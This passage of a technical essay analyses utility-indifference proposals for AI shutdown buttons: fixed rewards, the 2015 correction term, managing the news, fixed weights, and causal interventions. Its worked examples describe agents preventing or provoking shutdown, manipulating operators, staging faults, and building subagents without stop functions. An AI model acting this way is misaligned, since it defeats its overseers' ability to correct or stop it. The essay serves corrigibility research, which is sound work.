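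The designers have to choose a value for *c*, and U_S on its own gives them no reason to prefer one value to another. The value matters because *c* is added only to the outcomes that follow a press. Adding 500 to the utility of every outcome wouldn't change an agent's choices, but adding it only to those outcomes does, because the agent compares them with the ones in which nobody presses.

Suppose that the agent's default action is worth *v* by U_N if no press comes, and that the probability of no press is *q*. If a press does come, the agent shuts down and gets *c*. The default action therefore has an expected utility of

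*qv* + (1 − *q*)*c*

Now give the agent a preventing action. It costs *k* in normal utility, perhaps because of the time it takes to mislead the programmers, and it raises the probability of no press by *d*. Its expected utility is

(*q* + *d*)(*v* − *k*) + (1 − *q* − *d*)*c*

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives what the agent gains by preventing:

*d*(*v* − *k* − *c*) − *qk*

The first part of this is the extra probability *d* of ending up with *v* − *k* where the agent would otherwise have had *c*. The second part is the cost *k*, which the agent also pays in the cases where no press was coming anyway. The gain is positive whenever

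*c* < *v* − *k* − *qk*/*d*

This proves Theorem 1 of the paper, which states that for any preventing action of this kind, the agent prefers prevention to the default whenever the shutdown reward is below some level. In the example of the factory machine that jammed its button, *c* is zero.

Theorem 2 is the mirror image. A causing action also costs *k*, but it lowers the probability of no press by *d*. The same subtraction now gives *d*(*c* − *v* + *k*) − *qk*, which is positive whenever

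*c* > *v* − *k* + *qk*/*d*

So for any action of this kind, a high enough reward makes the agent prefer to cause its own shutdown.

Suppose the factory machine's default plan is worth 10, counting output in hundreds of units, and the probability that the operator doesn't press the button is 0.5. The machine could talk the operator out of pressing it, which would reduce the value of its output to 9 and raise that probability to 0.9. Or it could stage an alarming fault, which would also reduce the value to 9 but lower the probability to 0.1.

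| Reward *c* | Default | Prevent the press | Cause the press | Best for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 | Prevent |
| 9 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 9.0 | Default |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Default |
| 12 | 11.0 | 9.3 | 11.7 | Cause |

Under the two formulas, the machine does better by preventing shutdown when *c* is below 7.75 and by causing shutdown when *c* is above 10.25. Between those values, it does neither and continues its work.

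The proofs are not specific to shutdown buttons. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* explains them with a gambler in a casino who has an even chance of winning $100 or $10, which is worth $55 on average. The casino offers to cut the big prize to $90 but raise the chance of winning it, bringing the average to $70. Any gambler who wants money should accept. An agent facing a shutdown button is in a similar position. If it gets more utility from one outcome than the other, it is worth giving up some utility to make the better outcome more likely.

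The theorems don't rule out every value of *c*, and in the example a whole range of values works. They also cover only actions that sacrifice some normal utility to change the odds of a press, and these aren't quite the same as manipulative actions. For example, an agent might spend extra effort making a subagent obey shutdown commands, and programmers who see this might become less inclined to press the button. That action fits the formula for prevention, but it is honest. Some manipulative actions, such as arranging for a press after bad luck, don't fit the formula.

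By the same formulas, if U_N subtracts another 2 for talking the operator out of pressing the button, the utility *k* lost by that action rises from 1 to 3, and the agent gains from it only when *c* is below 3.25. The penalty therefore helps, but it doesn't change the threshold for any method it doesn't name.

### Causing the press

An agent that wants to be shut down is probably harmless if it can reach its own shutdown button. *Shutdown-seeking AI* builds a proposal on this idea, and argues that such an agent would simply push the button without first gathering resources or defending itself.

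Soares and colleagues were concerned about an agent that can't press the shutdown button itself. It needs a person to press it, and people do that when an AI does something bad. If the reward for shutting down is large enough, the agent might deliberately cause the kind of harm the button is meant to stop, to convince its programmers to switch it off.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) drops the requirement that an agent must not cause shutdown requests. Thorstad doesn't assume that encouraging shutdown is undesirable when the agent's own actions would lead to catastrophe. He has a point, since most people would want a machine that discovers a dangerous fault in itself to say so, even if this makes someone more likely to press the shutdown button.

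But relaxing the requirement would not make the fixed reward work. An agent with *c* set too high wants the button pressed whether or not it is already dangerous, and it will create danger if that is the easiest way to get the button pressed. Thorstad's exception makes sense for an agent that cares about the catastrophe, but a fixed reward for being off doesn't make the agent care about it.

The example also shows that it is harder to keep the machine from causing presses than from preventing them. The machine starts to prevent presses only when *c* is 2.25 below the value of its work, but it starts to cause them when *c* is just 0.25 above it. This is because manipulation reduces the machine's output, which counts only if the button is not pressed. After the machine stages a fault, the button goes unpressed only one time in ten, so the lost output rarely matters.

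If the machine could make the button press certain, it could ruin its whole production run in doing so and still collect the full reward. The upper limit on *c* is then exactly 10, however much output the manipulation destroys.

### Why the right reward does not stay right

The width of the safe range depends on how much manipulation lowers the agent's utility. In the example, each of the two manipulative actions lowers it by 1, and the safe range runs from 7.75 to 10.25, so the designers might fix the reward at a number in the middle. If each action lowers utility by 0.1 instead, the range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. At 0.01, it runs from 9.9775 to 10.0025. If manipulation causes no loss of utility, only the value 10 is left.

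A more capable agent will often be able to manipulate people with less effort. A clumsy machine may have to stop work for a day to barricade its shutdown button, while one that understands its operators may need only a well-chosen sentence in a routine report. The margin for error is therefore smallest for the most capable agents, which are the ones people would most want to be able to switch off.

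The value 10 is the utility of the best plan open to the agent if nobody presses, and Soares and colleagues chose *c* by that rule. The agent then gets the same utility whether or not somebody presses. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates this case too with a casino game. A coin toss decides whether the player gets a red box or a blue box, and each box holds $100. Because the boxes hold the same amount, the player gains nothing from a change in the odds. An offer to raise the chance of red to 75% by taking $10 out of the blue box would lower the player's average from $100 to $97.50.

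Equal payoffs remove the incentive to manipulate without creating one against it. If preventing the press doesn't reduce its payoff, the agent expects 10 whether or not it does so, and the formula doesn't determine which it chooses. An agent that could press its own button with certainty would also expect 10 from either pressing or working, so it would have no reason to work.

The more serious problem is that, to set *c* when they build the agent, the designers must know how much normal utility its best plan will yield, which means predicting how well it will do at its task. Soares and colleagues point out that the designers may not know this at that stage. Even if they predict it correctly, that utility can change by a large amount once the agent is running.

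Their example is an agent that is at first indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery. It can now do much more for U_N by staying on, so *c* is now too low. Suppose the factory machine's prospects double from 10 to 20 while the reward stays at 10. If the machine can still raise the probability that the button isn't pressed from 0.5 to 0.9, it will give up more than 4 of its 20 to do so.

Bad luck has the opposite effect. If a breakdown cuts the machine's prospects to 5, leaving the button alone is worth 7.5, while staging a fault that ruins its entire output but gets the button pressed nine times in ten is worth 9. So the machine will sacrifice all its remaining work to get itself switched off. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* says that rescaling the two functions to match can work "for a single moment", but the agent's options keep changing.

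Operators could try to reset the reward by hand whenever the machine's prospects changed. They would have to learn of each change as soon as the machine did, then estimate its value under U_N to within a margin of error that shrinks as manipulation gets easier. The machine already calculates its expected utility whenever it chooses an action, so Soares and colleagues turned to a variation on Armstrong's technique, which leaves U_S unchanged and adds a correction determined by the machine's own expectations.

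## The 2015 correction term and machines built without an off switch

The fixed reward failed because the designers had to choose it in advance, while the value of the agent's work kept changing. In the main proposal of the 2015 paper, Soares and colleagues replaced it with an amount that the agent calculates separately for each action it considers. This removes the agent's reason to spend resources on simple ways of making a press of the shutdown button more or less likely, but it also removes any reason to spend resources on a stop function in the machines it builds.

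The 2015 paper first drops two simplifications. The agent can now observe more than the state of the button, so some of its possible observations include a press and the rest don't. The shutdown utility, U_S, can also depend on the agent's first action as well as its second. If the agent uses its first action to build a successor that nobody can stop, switching off the original hardware achieves little, and U_S must be able to score that outcome as a failure.

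### The bonus and the penalty

The combined utility function is:

- *U* = U_N if nobody presses the button
- *U* = U_S + *f*(*a*₁) if somebody does

Here *a*₁ is the agent's first action, and *f* is the correction term:

*f*(*a*₁) = E[U_N | no press; *a*₁] − E[U_S | press; *a*₁]

The first expectation is the agent's expected normal utility after taking *a*₁ if nobody presses the button. The second is its expected shutdown utility after taking *a*₁ if somebody does.

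Soares and colleagues call the first part a bonus and the second a penalty. Suppose the factory machine expects 10 from its work if nobody interrupts it, and an orderly shutdown is worth 3 under U_S. The bonus is 10 and the penalty is 3, so *f* is 7. After a press, the machine gets 3 + 7 = 10, the same as it expects without a press. Without the penalty, a press would be worth 13, so the machine would try to get itself switched off. If only the bonus were missing, the machine would try to prevent a press, which would be worth 0.

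The correction also adjusts when the machine's prospects change. When they double to 20, *f* rises to 17, and when a breakdown cuts them to 5, *f* falls to 2. In each case a press is worth exactly as much to the machine as no press, and no operator has to notice the change or reset anything.

Armstrong's formulas had the same form, but they balanced the two outcomes of a random device behind the button. The 2015 formula refers directly to the press, so it needs no such device. However, both a press and no press must remain possible, and Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, include this condition in their version of the result. If the machine could weld the button so that a press had zero probability, the second expectation would be an average over no cases, and *f* would be undefined.

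### Why the definition is not circular

The formula seems to define *f* in terms of itself. To calculate *f*, the agent has to predict what it will do after the button is pressed. It will do whatever maximizes *U*, which contains *f*.

The circularity disappears because *f* depends only on the first action. That action is already fixed when the agent chooses its second, so *f* adds the same amount to every remaining option. Suppose that after a press the machine can shut down in an orderly way, cut the power at once or carry on working, and that U_S scores these at 3, 1 and −5. Adding 7 turns the scores into 10, 8 and 2. The orderly shutdown still comes first, as it would for any value of *f*.

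So the agent can first find the second action with the highest U_S for every observation that includes a press, and the one with the highest U_N for every other observation. It can then average the resulting utilities over the observations it might make after *a*₁ and subtract one average from the other to get *f*(*a*₁).

This also proves Theorem 3, which states that an agent that observes a press chooses its second action exactly as a U_S maximizer would. The agent therefore meets the first of the five requirements, shutting down when someone presses the button.

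### What the agent does before a press

Theorem 4 concerns the choice of the first action. Write *v*_N(*a*₁) for the normal utility that the agent expects from *a*₁ if nobody presses. The proof works out what *a*₁ is worth under *U* in each case:

- Without a press, *U* is just U_N, so the agent expects *v*_N(*a*₁).
- With a press, it expects E[U_S | press; *a*₁] plus the correction. The correction subtracts that same expectation and adds *v*_N(*a*₁), so the agent again expects *v*_N(*a*₁).

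The probability of a press only determines the weight of each case. Since the two cases have equal value, the expected utility of *a*₁ is *v*_N(*a*₁) whatever the weights are, and the agent picks the action with the highest *v*_N.

In the earlier example, a badly chosen fixed reward led the machine to prevent or cause a press. Under the corrected function, its default plan is worth 10 and each manipulation is worth 9, however much it changes the chance of a press. Even if manipulation reduced the value by only 0.01, to 9.99, the machine would still choose the default plan. The designers no longer have to choose a reward from a safe range that shrinks as the machine gets better at manipulating people.

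The result has two weaknesses. First, when the agent can influence the button without losing expected utility, the default and the manipulation are tied, and the theorem doesn't determine which the agent will choose. Second, *v*_N is an expectation *given that nobody presses* the button. The agent can raise it by arranging for the button to be pressed after bad luck, so that only the lucky cases count. Because of this behavior, called managing the news, the agent does not meet the second and third requirements after all.

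Theorem 5 restates this result in terms of belief. The agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N maximizer would if it were convinced the button would not be pressed. If the button is not pressed, *U* equals U_N, so the agent also chooses its second action as a U_N maximizer would.

The agent doesn't hold the false belief. It may know that an operator plans to press the button at noon, but it will still start a day-long production run at 11:55 if that would be the best plan if nobody were going to press the button. The half-finished batch might make shutdown slower or more dangerous, but the correction term offsets any loss this causes the agent under U_S.

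Soares and colleagues say the fifth requirement, maximizing U_N when nothing else is at stake, is met "for an appropriate interpretation". The fourth requirement, about subagents that obey shutdown commands, is not met at all.

### The construction project

Their example of the failure is an agent that, at the start of a construction project, is going to write the new software that will control all the heavy machinery. It could make the machinery halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but doing so takes a little time and computing power that the agent could use for building.

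Suppose machinery with a stop function is worth 10 under U_N if nobody presses the button, and 0 under U_S if somebody does. Leaving the function out saves a little work, which raises the value under U_N to 10.01. But if somebody then presses the button, the cranes keep moving, and this outcome is worth −1,000 under U_S.

| | With a stop function | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses | 10 | 10.01 |
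| U_S if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction *f* | 10 | 1,010.01 |
| *U* if somebody presses | 10 | 10.01 |

The correction for machinery without a stop function is 10.01 − (−1,000) = 1,010.01. This cancels the loss of 1,000, so the agent expects 10.01 whether or not anyone presses the button. It expects only 10 from the safer machinery, so it leaves the stop function out to gain 0.01.

More generally, by Theorem 6, the agent prefers whichever of two actions is better under U_N, however small the difference and however much worse that action is under U_S. The proof again relies on Theorem 4, because an action's expected utility is *v*_N, which doesn't depend on the shutdown score. Making U_S harsher doesn't fix this. If designers scored the runaway machinery at −1,000,000, the correction would rise to 1,000,010.01 and the agent would make the same choice.

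This doesn't contradict Theorem 3. When someone presses the button, the agent switches to U_S and picks the best second action available. It may shut itself down properly, and it would stop the cranes if it could. But its first action had already determined what the cranes would respond to, and U_S had no influence on that choice.

An agent without the correction would have behaved better on this point. Suppose the designers used U_N without a press and U_S with one. Leaving out the stop function would gain 0.01 if nobody presses and lose 1,000 if somebody does, so the agent would include the function as long as it thought the chance of a press was more than about 1 in 100,000. But a press would lower this agent's utility by 10, so it would also have a reason to block the button. If it made a press unlikely enough, it would no longer have a reason to include the stop function. The correction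 removes the reason to block the button, but it does so by making the agent indifferent to how well a shutdown would go.

Soares and colleagues point out that the agent would face the same choice as it does with the cranes whenever it acquired hardware, started new processes or rewrote its own source code, and that it would accept no inconvenience to keep its shutdown behavior. Theorem 3 assumes that the agent still runs the original decision rule when the button is pressed, which may no longer be true by then.

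The result still allows machines to have a working off switch by luck. The agent would install an emergency stop that keeps cranes from colliding, because this helps the building work and so serves U_N. It would connect that stop to the operators' button only if doing so helped the project or at least did not hinder it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* finds a comparable weakness in its own naive version of indifference, where the system may reuse the shutdown button's physical or computing resources for a slight benefit and has no incentive to preserve its shutdown properties in subagents. The paper suggests giving the system, on shutdown, the utility it would have expected had it avoided shutdown. This might remove the gain from dismantling the button, but it would not by itself give the system a reason to keep the button.

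Soares and colleagues also say that Armstrong's version of indifference avoids this failure, although its agents still take bad gambles because they act as if they had false beliefs. It is hard to see how it avoids the failure. By one of Armstrong's own lemmas, the agent doesn't care about actions that affect only its later goal. If that goal is U_S, leaving the cranes without a stop function affects nothing else, apart from the 0.01 in favor of doing so.

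### When ignoring the later goal is right

Armstrong and O'Rourke use the example of a robot to show why anyone would want a correction that makes an agent ignore what it will care about later. Early in the evening, the robot gives wristbands at the entrance of a concert venue to people old enough to drink. Later it serves drinks at the bar to anyone with a wristband. In their model, half of the attendees are under age, and looks correctly indicate a person's age two times in three. A human checks one attendee in a hundred, corrects any mistake with the wristband and penalizes the robot for it.

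If the designers add the reward for the door to the reward for the bar, the robot gives everybody a wristband. It expects a reward of 0.99 that way, because nearly everyone becomes a customer, and only about 0.50 if it goes by people's looks. If it switches from one reward to the other with a correction in between, the correction cancels whatever the extra wristbands would have earned at the bar, so the robot goes back to giving wristbands only to people who look old enough.

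The designers of this robot want its work at the door to be independent of its later interest in selling drinks, whereas the designers of the construction agent want the software it writes now to reflect what it will need to do after a button press. Both agents have the same kind of correction, which doesn't distinguish a later goal that would corrupt the present work from one that the present work should serve.

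### Requirements 4 and 5

The agent's choice at the building site follows from the fifth requirement, if "maximize U_N" is taken literally. A pure U_N maximizer that expected no press would take the extra 0.01 every time, since U_N contains nothing about stop functions. Replacing *f* with another formula wouldn't change the result if the agent still chose its first action exactly as that maximizer does. An agent that maximizes normal utility without exception until someone presses the button can't give up any of that utility to keep its subagents stoppable.

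So one of the two requirements has to give way. Soares and colleagues ask what it should mean for an agent to preserve its shutdown behavior but maximize U_N "otherwise", and how much time and effort it should be willing to spend on preserving that behavior. They leave the question open, but they reject the answer that the agent should preserve its shutdown behavior no matter what. Such an agent would use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down if asked.

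Suppose that a day of testing makes the construction agent 99.9% sure that the cranes will stop on command, and that a second day would make it 99.99% sure. If no amount of building can outweigh an improvement in its ability to shut down, the agent will prefer the second day of testing to a day of building, and likewise for every day after that. It never becomes completely certain, so it never starts building. A cut-off at 99.9% would end the testing, but then the agent would look for the easiest plan that just reached the cut-off, and the designers would have to be sure they had set it correctly.

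Instead of a cut-off, the designers could set an exchange rate between the two functions. If a loss of 1,000 under U_S counts as much as a loss of 1 under U_N, the agent will include a stop function that lowers U_N by 0.01 and leave out one that lowers it by 1.5. The designers can't derive this rate from either function, just as they can't derive the size of the fixed reward.

Soares and colleagues thought this conflict looked harder to fix than managing the news, because compensating the agent for utility it destroys in the event of shutdown seemed central to how indifference works. They suspected, but did not claim to have proved, that no simple combination of U_N and U_S of this kind could meet all five requirements. The conflict doesn't prove that nobody can build an agent that gives up some utility to keep its off switch.

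A commenter on Arbital's article objected that indifference deals only with symptoms. The commenter had understood the interest in corrigibility to come from the idea that an agent should have some intellectual humility. The building site example partly supports this objection. The designers want a button because U_N may be wrong, but nothing in the corrected function represents that possibility. An agent that took it into account would see little reason to leave the cranes without a stop function for an extra 0.01 under U_N. But nobody had a formal account of such humility in 2015, and indifference was at least precise enough for people to find out where it failed.

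### A minus sign in front of a utility function

Soares and colleagues add in a footnote that an agent with many actions and observations, instead of the two actions in their model, would need a bonus and a penalty for every partial history, meaning every possible sequence of actions and observations so far. They leave these terms out.

Arbital describes an objection by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein that concerns this longer setting. The objection is to an offset equal to the highest normal utility the agent can expect minus the highest shutdown utility it can expect. The article traces the offset to Armstrong's 2010 report, but that report adjusted a single utility function, and the version with two functions is much closer to *f*. Arbital applies the rule of thumb "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function," because the offset subtracts U_S and so grows as the expected outcome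 of a shutdown gets worse.

Because the agent's expectations change over time, its designers must choose which value of the offset it uses when reasoning about its future, and either choice causes problems.

Suppose first that the agent judges the future by the offset it has today. On Monday, the construction agent expects 10 from building and 0 from an orderly shutdown, so its offset is 10. It would give the cranes a stop function, as the designers want, because without one a press would be worth −1,000 + 10 = −990. But the agent also foresees that a new contract may raise the value of its work to 20 on Tuesday. Its Tuesday self would recalculate the offset as 20 and be indifferent to a press. By Monday's offset, a press on Tuesday is worth only 10, against 20 for carrying on. On Monday the agent therefore disagrees with what it will do on Tuesday, and has a reason to rewrite its later self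 or block the button before then. The lottery winner had the same problem with the fixed reward, but here it arises a day earlier.

The designers can avoid the agent's disagreement with its Tuesday self by writing the recalculated offsets into the utility function, so that the agent judges each possible future by the offset it would have there. But if the agent considers leaving out the stop function, it predicts that the offset will rise by 1,000 to match the damage, just as *f* does in the table above. It therefore behaves as if U_N were its entire utility function. If it can modify itself, it will remove its shutdown function whenever doing so brings any gain under U_N.

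The agent has no incentive to make shutdowns disastrous, though the rule about minus signs might suggest otherwise. The offset grows by exactly as much as the outcome worsens, so the agent is indifferent to the damage. It would gain only if it could make the expected shutdown look worse in the calculation than it really was, but in the 2015 model the calculation uses the agent's own honest expectations.

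Armstrong and O'Rourke later worked out a correction for an agent that acts over many steps and changes from one reward to another at a set time. Just after the change, the agent gets a single payment equal to the most it could still have expected under the old reward minus what it now expects under the new one. They prove that the agent acts optimally for the old reward up to the change and for the new reward afterwards. This result is the counterpart of Theorems 3 to 5. They also admit that the arrangement isn't stable, because an agent that deleted the correction would neither gain nor lose expected reward. Its goal therefore gives it no reason to preserve the code that keeps it indifferent.

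To fix this, they suggest subtracting slightly less than the full amount expected under the new reward. The agent then keeps a small share of what it will earn later, which gives it some reason to preserve the correction. They think it would probably still behave as the theorem describes.

The same adjustment to the shutdown formula would make the agent care a little about U_S. If the penalty covered only 99% of the expected shutdown utility, a press with the unstoppable cranes would be worth 10.01 − 10 = 0.01, and the agent would include the stop function whenever it put the chance of a press above 1 in 1,000. But the agent would then no longer value a press and no press equally. If it could cut the chance of a press to 1 in 10,000 by giving up 0.005 in utility, it could leave out the stop function, guard the button, and expect 10.004 instead of the 10 it would get from the safe design.

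## Pressing the button after bad luck, and the repairs tried

The other failure of the 2015 correction term is called managing the news. The agent plans its first action as if nobody will press the shutdown button, so it can gain by having the button pressed whenever something goes wrong.

### The coin and the arm

Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss that is worth 10 under U_N if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent can watch the coin, or first build a tiny arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

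- Watch: in the cases without a press, the coin is as likely to land heads as tails, so the agent expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.
- Build the arm: the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent expects 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10.

The agent builds the arm because it increases the agent's compensation for a press, although the coin will still land tails half the time. The correction term raises the utility of a press to the utility the agent expects if the button isn't pressed, and the arm has raised that expectation from 5 to 10. If the coin lands tails, the agent shuts down and scores the result as highly as heads.

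The agent would build the arm even if that used up 4 units, because heads would still be worth 6, more than the 5 from watching. This is consistent with Theorem 4, by which the agent picks the action with the highest expected U_N given no press, because the arm raises that expected value.

The name for this behavior comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1981 criticized evidential decision theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". The theory tells people to choose the action they would be happiest to learn they had taken. Someone who followed it might avoid the doctor because people who see doctors are more often ill. Soares and colleagues thought some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem, and left the details to later work.

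However, changing the agent's general decision theory would not be enough. The agent will still build the arm even if it uses ordinary causal probabilities for what follows each action, because the correction term averages over the cases where the button is not pressed.

### Gambles, good news and provocation

Benja Fallenstein, one of the paper's authors, later gave a version with a lottery. The agent buys a ticket and builds a device that presses the shutdown button unless the ticket wins. The button stays unpressed only if the ticket wins, so the agent values the plan as if winning were certain. Yudkowsky called this an "infinite improbability drive", because the agent acts as if it could make any event happen, however unlikely, by arranging for the button to be pressed if the event doesn't occur.

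Suppose the factory machine's usual plan is worth 10. An untested process has one chance in 100 of producing 20, and otherwise it wrecks the production line and produces nothing, so it is worth 0.2 on average. If the machine can arrange for the shutdown button to be pressed when the process fails, it scores the process at 20 and tries it. In 99 cases out of 100, the process ruins the line and the machine switches itself off.

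The same reasoning gives the agent a motive to *prevent* presses that follow good luck. If somebody has already built an arm that presses the button on heads, the only cases without a press are tails, which are worth nothing. Removing the arm brings the agent's expectation back up to 5. Soares and colleagues consider the same problem with programmers in place of the arm. U_N may be wrong, so an outcome the agent considers excellent may alarm the programmers and lead them to try to press the button, which exists for this situation. The agent would then have an incentive to change the programmers so that they no longer react that way.

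An agent that can't reach its own button can get people to press it. It might commit in advance to doing something destructive whenever its results are disappointing, so that the programmers shut it down in exactly those cases. It has to commit before it sees the bad news, because it gains only by changing what it expects beforehand. Afterward, it values a press no more than carrying on. An agent with too large a fixed reward for shutdown would instead cause harm at any time to get the button pressed.

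### Sending the signal through a random event

Armstrong pointed out to Fallenstein that his original correction referred to a random event that could block the button's signal, not to the press itself. Fallenstein wrote this out for an agent with two utility functions:

- *U* = U_N if nobody presses, or if somebody presses and the event blocks the signal
- *U* = U_S − E[U_S | press, signal transmitted; *a*₁] + E[U_N | press, signal blocked; *a*₁] if somebody presses and the signal gets through

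After the button is pressed, the agent expects the utility it would get under U_N if the signal were blocked, whether or not the signal gets through.

This solves the problem in the coin example. If the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the agent scores the result as tails with a blocked signal, which is worth nothing. The arm is therefore worth 5, the same as watching, so the agent won't give up anything to build it. Pressing the button also can't turn a losing lottery ticket into a winning one.

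The repair depends on the agent having no influence over the random event. If it had some, it could make sure somebody presses the button and build a device that blocks the signal only when the ticket wins, and the trick would work again. Fallenstein saw no way to bring the trick back when the event is independent of everything else, but had no proof that none exists.

Even then, the agent still acts as if the signal could never get through, and Fallenstein showed how it could lose everything this way.

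Suppose the event blocks the signal once in 10¹⁰⁰ times. The agent owns 100 units of money, and it finds a businessperson who owns 1,000. It promises to have its button pressed and proposes a bet. If the signal gets through, the agent pays the businessperson 100, and if the event blocks the signal, the businessperson pays the agent 1,000. The businessperson is almost certain to gain 100. The agent considers only the blocked case, so it values the bet at 1,100, against 100 for keeping its money. The signal gets through, and the agent pays the 100 and shuts down.

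The agent arranges its own shutdown so that it can place the bet, which the third of the five requirements forbids. This is the harmful part, since merely being bad with money would be harmless. Anyone who knew the formula could also offer such bets on purpose. Fallenstein tried a variant that avoids averaging over cases the agent might make impossible, but found that the agent still had the same incentive.

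### Fixed weights and an asteroid

Arbital describes a simpler rule with no correction term. Until somebody presses the button, the agent scores an action *a* by

0.75 × E[U_N | no press; *a*] + 0.25 × E[U_S | press; *a*]

The weights stay the same no matter how likely a press really is. The hope is that an agent that treats the chance of a press as fixed at 25% will see no point in trying to change it.

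Fixed weights do better than the correction term in the building site example, where the agent left a stop function out of its cranes to gain 0.01 under U_N. Cranes without the function scored −1,000 under U_S. With a weight of one quarter on U_S, that becomes −250, which far outweighs the gain, so an agent with fixed weights would include the function. By setting the weights, the designers have in effect decided how much utility under U_N the agent should give up for a given gain under U_S.

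But the agent can still choose the outcomes in which the button is pressed. In Arbital's example, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, which would be very bad under U_N. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes.

To put numbers on this, let U_N be 100 if the asteroid misses and 0 if it hits, and let an orderly shutdown be worth 10 under U_S in either case. Suppose the agent could also launch a mission with an even chance of saving the Earth:

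| Plan | Real chance that the Earth survives | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1% | 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.25 |
| Launch the mission | 50% | 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 10 = 40 |
| Press the button if the asteroid strikes | 1% | 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 10 = 77.5 |

The agent prefers rigging the button to launching the mission. It could do both, but once it has rigged the button, the mission adds nothing to its score, so it won't launch if launching takes any effort. Arbital describes the agent as acting as if its commitment cut the chance of a strike to 25%. By the same method, it could act as if a lottery ticket had a 75% chance of winning.

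According to Arbital, the rule does avoid one failure. An agent that scored outcomes by U_N if the button wasn't pressed and by U_S if it was might see the asteroid coming, notice that a strike matters less under U_S, and try to get the button pressed for that reason. The rule avoids this because its weights are fixed, so a press can't make U_S count for more.

### An action that fits its own forecast

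Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor looked for a way to use the real chance of a press as the weight, without giving the agent a reason to change it. Arbital introduces their idea through a simplified version, in which the agent searches for a "stable" action *a*₀. An action is stable if no alternative *a* gets a higher score on

P(no press | *a*₀) × E[U_N | no press; *a*] + P(press | *a*₀) × E[U_S | press; *a*]

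The weights come from *a*₀ and stay fixed while the agent compares *a*₀ with the alternatives. A stable action is therefore the best response to the button-press probability that the action itself produces.

With the asteroid, there may be no such action. Suppose that a strike is equally bad under both utility functions, and that the agent starts by assuming a 10% chance of a press. Pressing only if the asteroid strikes then appears to lower the chance of a strike to 10%. But the asteroid is actually 99% likely to strike, so this plan makes a press 99% likely. If the agent assumes a 99% chance of a press instead, its best plan is to press only if the asteroid misses, which appears to lower the chance of a strike to 1%. That plan makes a press only 1% likely, which makes the first plan look best again, so the search alternates between the two plans forever.

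Choosing between the two plans at random doesn't help. If each had an even chance, a press would be 50% likely but no longer linked to the strike. The strike would look 99% likely, compared with 50% under either plan alone.

If U_S did not depend on the asteroid, the search would succeed but give a bad result. Pressing the button if the asteroid strikes would be the best plan at any weight short of certainty, so the agent would settle on the trick the rule was meant to prevent.

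### Holding the button still

Olah and Taylor's actual proposal replaces ordinary conditioning with a causal intervention, an idea associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent considers what would happen if something from outside held the button up or pushed it down, regardless of what normally moves it, rather than the cases in which nobody happens to press it. Holding the button up doesn't make an asteroid strike less likely, so the agent gains nothing by linking the press to the strike. The intervention also removes the problems with the coin and the lottery ticket.

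Taylor's post *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* credits Olah with the idea and states it in general terms. The agent should pursue its goal but ignore any effect its action has through a particular channel, here the button. The channel could also be the program that calculates an AI's reward. An AI that ignored effects through that program would have no incentive to rewrite it to get more reward.

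The post lets the agent randomize, so what it chooses is a probability distribution over actions, *d*. To score an alternative distribution *d′*, it defines

*v_d*(*d′*) = E[*U*(*C*)]

where the outcome *C* comes from a two-step calculation. The agent first draws an action from *d* and works out whether that action leads to a press. It then draws a second action from *d′* and works out what that would achieve if an outside force put the button in the state found in the first step. The distribution *d* is optimal if no *d′* scores higher than *d* itself. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard result used to prove that games have equilibria, guarantees that at least one optimal distribution exists. So the search always has an answer.

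*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* tries the rule out on a small game with four actions:

| Action | Does it lead to a press? | Utility with the button held up | Utility with the button held down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes, by people | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

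No single action is stable. If the agent plans to make 10 paperclips, people will press the button, and the agent would then do better to shut down at once. If it plans to shut down at once, nobody will press the button, and it would do better to make 10 paperclips. The only optimal distribution mixes these two actions, each with probability one half under the utilities in the table. Both actions then score 5, while destroying the button scores 4.5 and pressing it scores 2.5.

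So the agent leaves the button alone, as intended, but its real utility is always zero. When the draw is for shutdown, nobody has pressed the button, and the agent makes no paperclips. When the draw is for paperclips, people press the button, and the agent gets no credit for the paperclips it makes. It would switch itself off half the time, regardless of what its operators did.

A longer game in the same post gives a similar result. The agent has ten steps, and people press the button when it has made eight paperclips. It scores one point for each paperclip if nobody presses the button, and one for each step it spends switched off if somebody does. After discussion of the post's suggested solution, a commenter worked out that the agent should set out to make ten paperclips with probability 5/9 and shut down at once with probability 4/9. The agent scores this policy at about 5.6, but the policy's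 real expected utility is about 1.1.

Another comment describes a more serious problem. Somebody tosses a fair coin and will press the button if it lands heads. The agent sees the coin and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. A paperclip is worth 6 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 4 if it isn't, and anything else is worth nothing. The sensible policy is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, which is worth 5 on average. But the agent reasons as if an outside force sets the button, which would make the coin irrelevant to whether the button is pressed. It therefore always makes paperclips, which are actually worth 3 on average.

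Someone replied that this was the purpose of the rule, since the coin matters only through the button. The first commenter answered that designers also want the agent to be able to notice signs of a coming press and respond to them, without trying to influence the press. Such an agent might see people preparing to shut it down, conclude that its goal was probably wrong, and begin a safe shutdown before it did more damage. An agent that followed the causal rule could watch its operators run for the button without learning anything about whether it should start lifting another steel beam.

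### Bad bets and bombs

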